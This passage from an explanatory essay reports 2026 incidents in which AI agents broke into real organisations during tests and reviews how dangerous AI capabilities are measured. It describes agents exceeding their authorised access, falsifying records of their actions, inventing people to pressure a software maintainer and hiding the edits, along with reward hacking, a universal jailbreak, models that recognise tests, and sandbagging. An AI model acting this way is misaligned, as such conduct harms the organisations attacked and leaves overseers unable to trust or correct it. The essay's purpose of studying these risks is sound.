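OpenAI calls the episode reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. It says that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scoring. An AI system sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

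| Motive | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scoring. This fits the rest of the evidence better than OpenAI's account does, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

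Most of these motives involve passing the test, but that doesn't easily explain why agents helped each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget, then decided, "Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag and thought the imaginary grader would fail them for it. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate in training, which rewarded them for working together through an official tool. The volunteers behaved differently from Russell's coffee robot, which protects itself so that it can finish its own task.

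The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set because it considered this manipulative. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

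This account has weaknesses. The investigators could not read such long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they flagged any important cuts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent inquiry on these terms, and called for the kind of access that official investigators have after a plane crash.

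The agents' written reasoning is still fairly good evidence of what they were trying to do. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the grader to look at it.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find secret data on a fictional network, and Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But they did have access, because Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other.

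| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
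| Unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, and at one point it tried to get money for a phone number so it could open the account. It cited the year shown on the computers, 2026, as part of its evidence that it was in a simulation, but that year was correct. The public software library's security system removed the package after about an hour.

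Anthropic saw no sign that any model pursued a goal of its own. It says the models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its more detailed account only partly supports this. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it continued the attack in all four.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate could be higher among runs that had an open route to the internet. Anthropic does not say how many did, and a model without such a route had no chance to misuse it.

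### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised behaviour far more often when it deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

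In the worst incident, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

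AISI gave the agents a goal but did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains their behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had enough information to solve the task properly. It attributes the deception to persistence, since deceiving people looked like a way to finish the task. It cannot yet say when, or how fully, the agents understood that the people were real.

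The incidents as a whole are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the companies' products, though some commentators wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported an attack before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and AISI has no models to sell.

### A badly configured tool or an agent exceeding its authority

One reading of these cases is that people set up powerful software badly. They assigned impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, left routes to the internet open or gave the models false information. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and instructions from its public products.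 OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the result is plausible because clear instructions also greatly reduced resistance in the shutdown experiments.

This reading rightly places responsibility on OpenAI rather than on the agents. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

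But bad configuration better explains how the agents were able to do these things than why they did them. The three Anthropic models all had the same false instructions, and only one stopped when it recognised a real target. The ExploitGym agents had clear orders to use one weakness. The transcripts show that they often regarded their actions as cheating, although Fortune's article, published before the investigators' report, suggested that they may not have.

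When blocked, the agents also looked for another way to the same goal, as the vehicle in the grid example did when it met a wall, and they kept looking for days. A tool, in the sense of a system that pursues nothing by itself, does not do this, so the second reading better describes the Hugging Face and AISI cases. It fits Anthropic's cases less well, because a model that wrongly thinks it is attacking a simulation has not knowingly exceeded its authority. Of Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7's runs fit it best.

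### Whether they had ends of their own

None of this makes the agents rivals in Ngo's sense, which would require large-scale goals that compete with ours. In every case, people set the task and the agents chose the means. Some Hugging Face agents gave up their own chance of success, which would be surprising in a system that values its survival. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

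The incidents support part of the instrumental convergence argument, because agents with different tasks used the same means. The agent with the spreadsheet and the agents attacking programs all tried to get internet access without permission. In a training experiment that allowed internet access, one agent looking for a protein file asked other agents for help, and another used exposed Hugging Face credentials, as the attackers did later. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's server. The agents sought access and resources far more clearly than they sought to stay switched on.

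They may have done so partly out of habit, because training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model. Such a habit could be dangerous in almost any task, even if it were not a goal in itself.

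The Hugging Face case also complicates the prediction by Hägele and colleagues that failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents. Hundreds of agents divided up the work and pursued the same aim for days, which is far from random error. But they did so because they were mistaken about how the test worked, and they learned little about the scoring from the attack.

Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both questions and thinks this could take weeks or months.

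All these incidents happened in tests with some safeguards switched off, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because two of the three organisations Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest cases.

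## Whether a dangerous level of capability could be recognised in advance

Anthropic took months to notice break-ins that its models had already committed. Noticing a dangerous ability before a model uses it is harder, and how hard depends on how early people want to know. They may want to forecast, years ahead, when AI will reach some level, to predict what the next model will be able to do before a company trains it, or only to recognise what a finished model can do before the company releases it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others.

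### The fire-alarm debate

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nothing short of AGI itself would convince everybody that AGI was close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time.

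Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking frightened. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He thought AI would produce evidence of danger, as a fire produces smoke, but never a shared signal that made it acceptable to react. When a computer beats the world champion at chess or Go, people can say that the game was easier than it looked.

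He also thought experts are bad at judging how far away a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one. Researchers tend to judge the distance by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

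Yudkowsky argues that a forecast of "fifty years" sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. He accepts that some of these forecasts were right, so his argument doesn't rest on picking out the ones that failed. A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive like this, even perfect forecasters would give no warning, but if it depends on steady improvement in something measurable, people should be able to see it getting nearer.

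Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually respond to a danger because evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment early. She agrees that being watched makes people less cautious, so the response may be too slow, but she sees no reason to expect people to do nothing.

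Events since then mostly support her. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were publicly warning about superintelligence, and no single event had made it acceptable to do so. But Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, that every sign would remain open to argument, has also held up, as the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI shows.

Grace suggests that an alarm might provide evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's own judgement, so a person who leaves the building can point to it. A capability threshold could serve the same purpose if people agreed on it beforehand. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drilled them. A threshold likewise needs a response agreed in advance, and companies can change their minds about that response. According to Semafor, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its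 safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Forecasts years ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date given was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

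The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Some of its authors expected events to take longer, and the scenario was not an average of their forecasts. Even so, the two groups' timelines differed by more than twenty years.

The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. The institute asked about a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. *AI 2027* begins with programming and assumes that automated AI research will soon supply the other abilities. The two groups could therefore agree about programming and still predict dates decades apart, because they disagree about whether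 something like Good's intelligence explosion will follow.

AI has already progressed faster than some forecasters expected. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

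Yudkowsky tested the quality of such forecasts at a conference where well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far away. He asked for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, the panel named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, slightly too late to prove that forecast wrong. The Winograd forecast was roughly right, but the panel's hesitation suggests that its confidence about the distant future didn't rest on any detailed model of progress.

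A wide range of dates is still useful for some decisions. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that an alien fleet will land in thirty years. Nobody would wait until the fleet was closer to start thinking about it. Whether the date is 2027 or 2050 matters more for costly measures, such as stopping development altogether.

### Sudden abilities

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its makers use more computing power to train it, so companies can predict this error fairly well for their next model. It is less clear whether particular abilities improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks, including three-digit arithmetic, on which small models did hardly better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and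 larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities arrive in this way, a company could test one model, find no dangerous abilities, and then train a larger model that has them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the method of scoring. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model has the same probability of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

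| Accuracy on each step | Ten steps all correct | 32 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would think it had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the jump became a smooth rise.

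This helps forecasters more than it helps potential victims. A hacker who can do most of the steps in an attack but fails at an essential one gets nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), GPT-5.5 could complete it. A real agent can also notice a failed step and try again, so its success rate may be much higher than the table implies.

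Later research found that scoring methods don't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even under measures that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. By tracking how far the jump moved, they could sometimes predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

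That warning would be of limited use because companies do more than make models bigger. They also add reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, and a new harness can change what a finished model achieves, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A correct prediction about the model alone could still miss what people later do with it.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR tries to track general ability across models with a measure called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

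*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's January 2026 table shows the horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

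A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in about 15 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Reaching a month's work would take about 5 months starting from 66 hours and about 20 months starting from 5 hours. Uncertainty about what an existing model can do therefore changes the forecast by more than a year, even if the trend continues.

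The interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To measure a horizon, it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones it had. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. By the summer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chart had stopped giving usable readings.

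A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, a simple pattern that the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed for AI agents, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 evidently failed fairly often at short tasks too. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. It matters more for a company's payroll, which has to be right every month, than for a hacker who can try a hundred times and needs only one success.

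Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks favour tidy problems over the messy ones that fill a working day, because they have to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

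Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about computer attacks, where success is more clearly defined than in most office work because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A model could still be unreliable at office work years after it became capable of dangerous attacks.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

Company thresholds avoid some of these problems because each covers one danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, sets two levels for cyberattacks. Roughly, a model is "High" if it could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for weaknesses that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems without human help.

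In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. This was a precaution, and OpenAI did not claim to have proved that the model met the definition. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

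OpenAI recognised the Critical level before the public could use the model. The warning was short, because the first Critical model came only about seven months after the first High one. It also came late for anyone exposed to models still under test, since the Hugging Face break-in happened seven weeks before OpenAI rated any model Critical.

A developer may say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability because it is hard to show by testing that a model lacks one. One successful attack is enough to show that a model has the ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or poor supporting software. It is therefore reasonable to treat a doubtful case as dangerous, although outsiders then can't tell whether a model labelled dangerous has the ability or its maker is just unsure.

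When a company releases a dangerous model with safeguards, safety depends on whether the safeguards work. Experts at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of getting past its safeguards on a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It added that this didn't mean the model was dangerous, and that any other company could have done the same.

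OpenAI based its next important decision on how a model behaved rather than on whether it had crossed a capability level. In late September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already released its predecessor, which had Critical hacking abilities, behind safeguards. Releasing one and holding back the other makes sense, because an able model that keeps to its limits may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't. The cyber levels, however, measure only ability. The product line wasn't delayed for long. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter (*AI #196*).

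### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. It calls this level "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means a sustained doubling of the speed of progress. This threshold could in principle give early warning of many dangers, because faster research would make them all arrive sooner.

The early evidence was weak. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey's faults included too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated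 R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and allowed AI tools on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed they had been about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

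In September, Anthropic published a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings, which could introduce errors that its staff would not be responsible for but might not notice.

The share of the work that Claude leads is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger than an estimate based on the index.

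METR then carried out a much more detailed investigation, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

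Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. That may be right, but it is uncertain because the interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR's own judgement was even less precise, since it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all the acceleration or only AI's part. If research is going twice as fast and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast.

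The test is slow because the doubling must be sustained. METR needed about a year of results to measure a change that began in October 2025. By then, it estimated, Anthropic had made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz extends the trend and suggests that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR, more cautiously, saw no sign of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it received more information.

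Another of METR's measures gave less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human would get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI system gets more improvement for the money. METR measured it using a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, spending roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, made training only about 1.5% faster.

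The two findings are compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, and that little of the gain came from work it did entirely alone. The contest measured work AI did alone, starting from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, and newer models may do better. Progress could therefore become dangerously fast while people are still involved at every stage, and anyone waiting for AI to replace researchers could miss it.

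### Models that notice tests

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But a model may recognise a test, because its training data includes a great deal about AI tests and because tests have recognisable features, such as invented company names and unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

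If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see a failure rate of 1%, while the rate in real use would be 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

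A model might do badly on tests of ability on purpose. It could do this without any lasting plan against humans, since it could have learned in training that people react badly when it displays certain skills. Testers can check for this by briefly training the model on the task. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models trained to hide their skills unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring out the hidden skills. The method works less well when testers can't provide good demonstrations, as may happen with skills beyond those of any human.

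A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real network. More realistic tests would help with models that behave well only when watched, but not with models that do harm because they make this mistake. For those, developers also need to make sure that a "simulated" network is actually simulated.

### Declaring general intelligence

It is harder to decide how to test whether a model is generally intelligent than whether it can break into computers. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a test for general intelligence for several years because, under the partnership they began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this condition changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by performance at economically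 valuable work. The Information reported that a 2023 agreement instead defined it by whether OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures earnings rather than general ability. A narrow system might pass by designing one very successful drug, and a general system might fail because its owner gave it away.

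In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end their revenue-sharing arrangement and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 in any case. An independent panel was sensible because a declaration would have favoured OpenAI over Microsoft. But the announcement didn't define the term, so the panel would still have had to decide what counts as AGI.

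The arrangement lasted six months. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and the announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison infers from this that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states this directly. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel to declare AGI or a formal duty for OpenAI to announce it. Although both companies had a strong reason to settle how AGI would be recognised, they decided it was easier to remove the question from their agreement.

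### Wang's statement

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he argued that the remaining obstacles to AI far surpassing humans in every field were specialised know-how, experimentation and what he called plumbing, and no longer intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and he opposed a "handover" of society to AI.

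Wang was responding to a claim made the day before by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that Wang called the hypothesis possibly the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. Wang compared the moment to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics competition. AI systems had been good at mathematics then before they became useful for programming and other practical work, and he expected the same to happen again.

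Accounts of the proof differ. Common Dreams called it unverified, and Raj wrote that mathematicians were still examining it. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved and reported only that Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. A few days later, Mowshowitz treated the hypothesis as proved and wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but people still have to confirm that the proved statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

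Even a correct proof would support only part of Wang's claim because, as Marcus points out, mathematics is a special case in which a computer can check the answers. Experimentation may also be a larger obstacle than Wang implies. A system that designed a perfect drug would still have to wait for a five-year trial to finish, however intelligent it was. Wang's argument is stronger for fields in which a computer can run the experiments, including much of AI research.

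The replies to Wang's statement were what Yudkowsky would have predicted. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and said the danger was the people who control the software. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with Wang's main point but objected that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or stop. Wang separately pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months for safety reasons, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on every company to use most of its computing power for customers instead of self-improvement.

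Outlook India notes that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold, so people can dispute Wang's claim indefinitely, and those who accept it don't know what to do next. OpenAI's Critical level is narrower, and OpenAI applies it to its own models. But it names an ability that testers can look for, and the rating was a reason to restrict who could use Astra's hacking skills. A list of such levels will still miss any danger that nobody thought to put on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the hacking skills OpenAI was testing for, but they also organised themselves into a group of hundreds, which that test wasn't designed to measure.

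## What researchers and the public believe about AI as tool, agent and threat

When the physicist told Wang that the danger was the people who control the software, she was treating AI as a tool. Many AI researchers would agree with her, while others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people hold each view, but the results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are asked.

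### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% (111 people) replied.

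They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on objections that came up in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The last three columns give each group's average rating:

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
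| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
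| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AI to remain a tool were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes them as seeing future AI as more like a species than a tool, although none of the nine statements mentions species.

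These are tendencies more than camps. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). Many people also gave answers from both sides. At least 20% must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first and 77% with the second. These two views are consistent, because people can exaggerate a real danger.

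The three groups hardly differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they differ much more on whether people could simply turn the AI off. This suggests that they disagree mainly about whether humans would stay in control, and less about whether machines would ever resist them. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

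The statement about tools is also hard to interpret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days finding ways around obstacles, but people had given them their task. Someone who expects future AI to behave like this could agree that it will have no goals "of its own" and still consider it an agent. So the 37% who agreed may include people who expect AI to be much more than a simple tool like a knife or a map.

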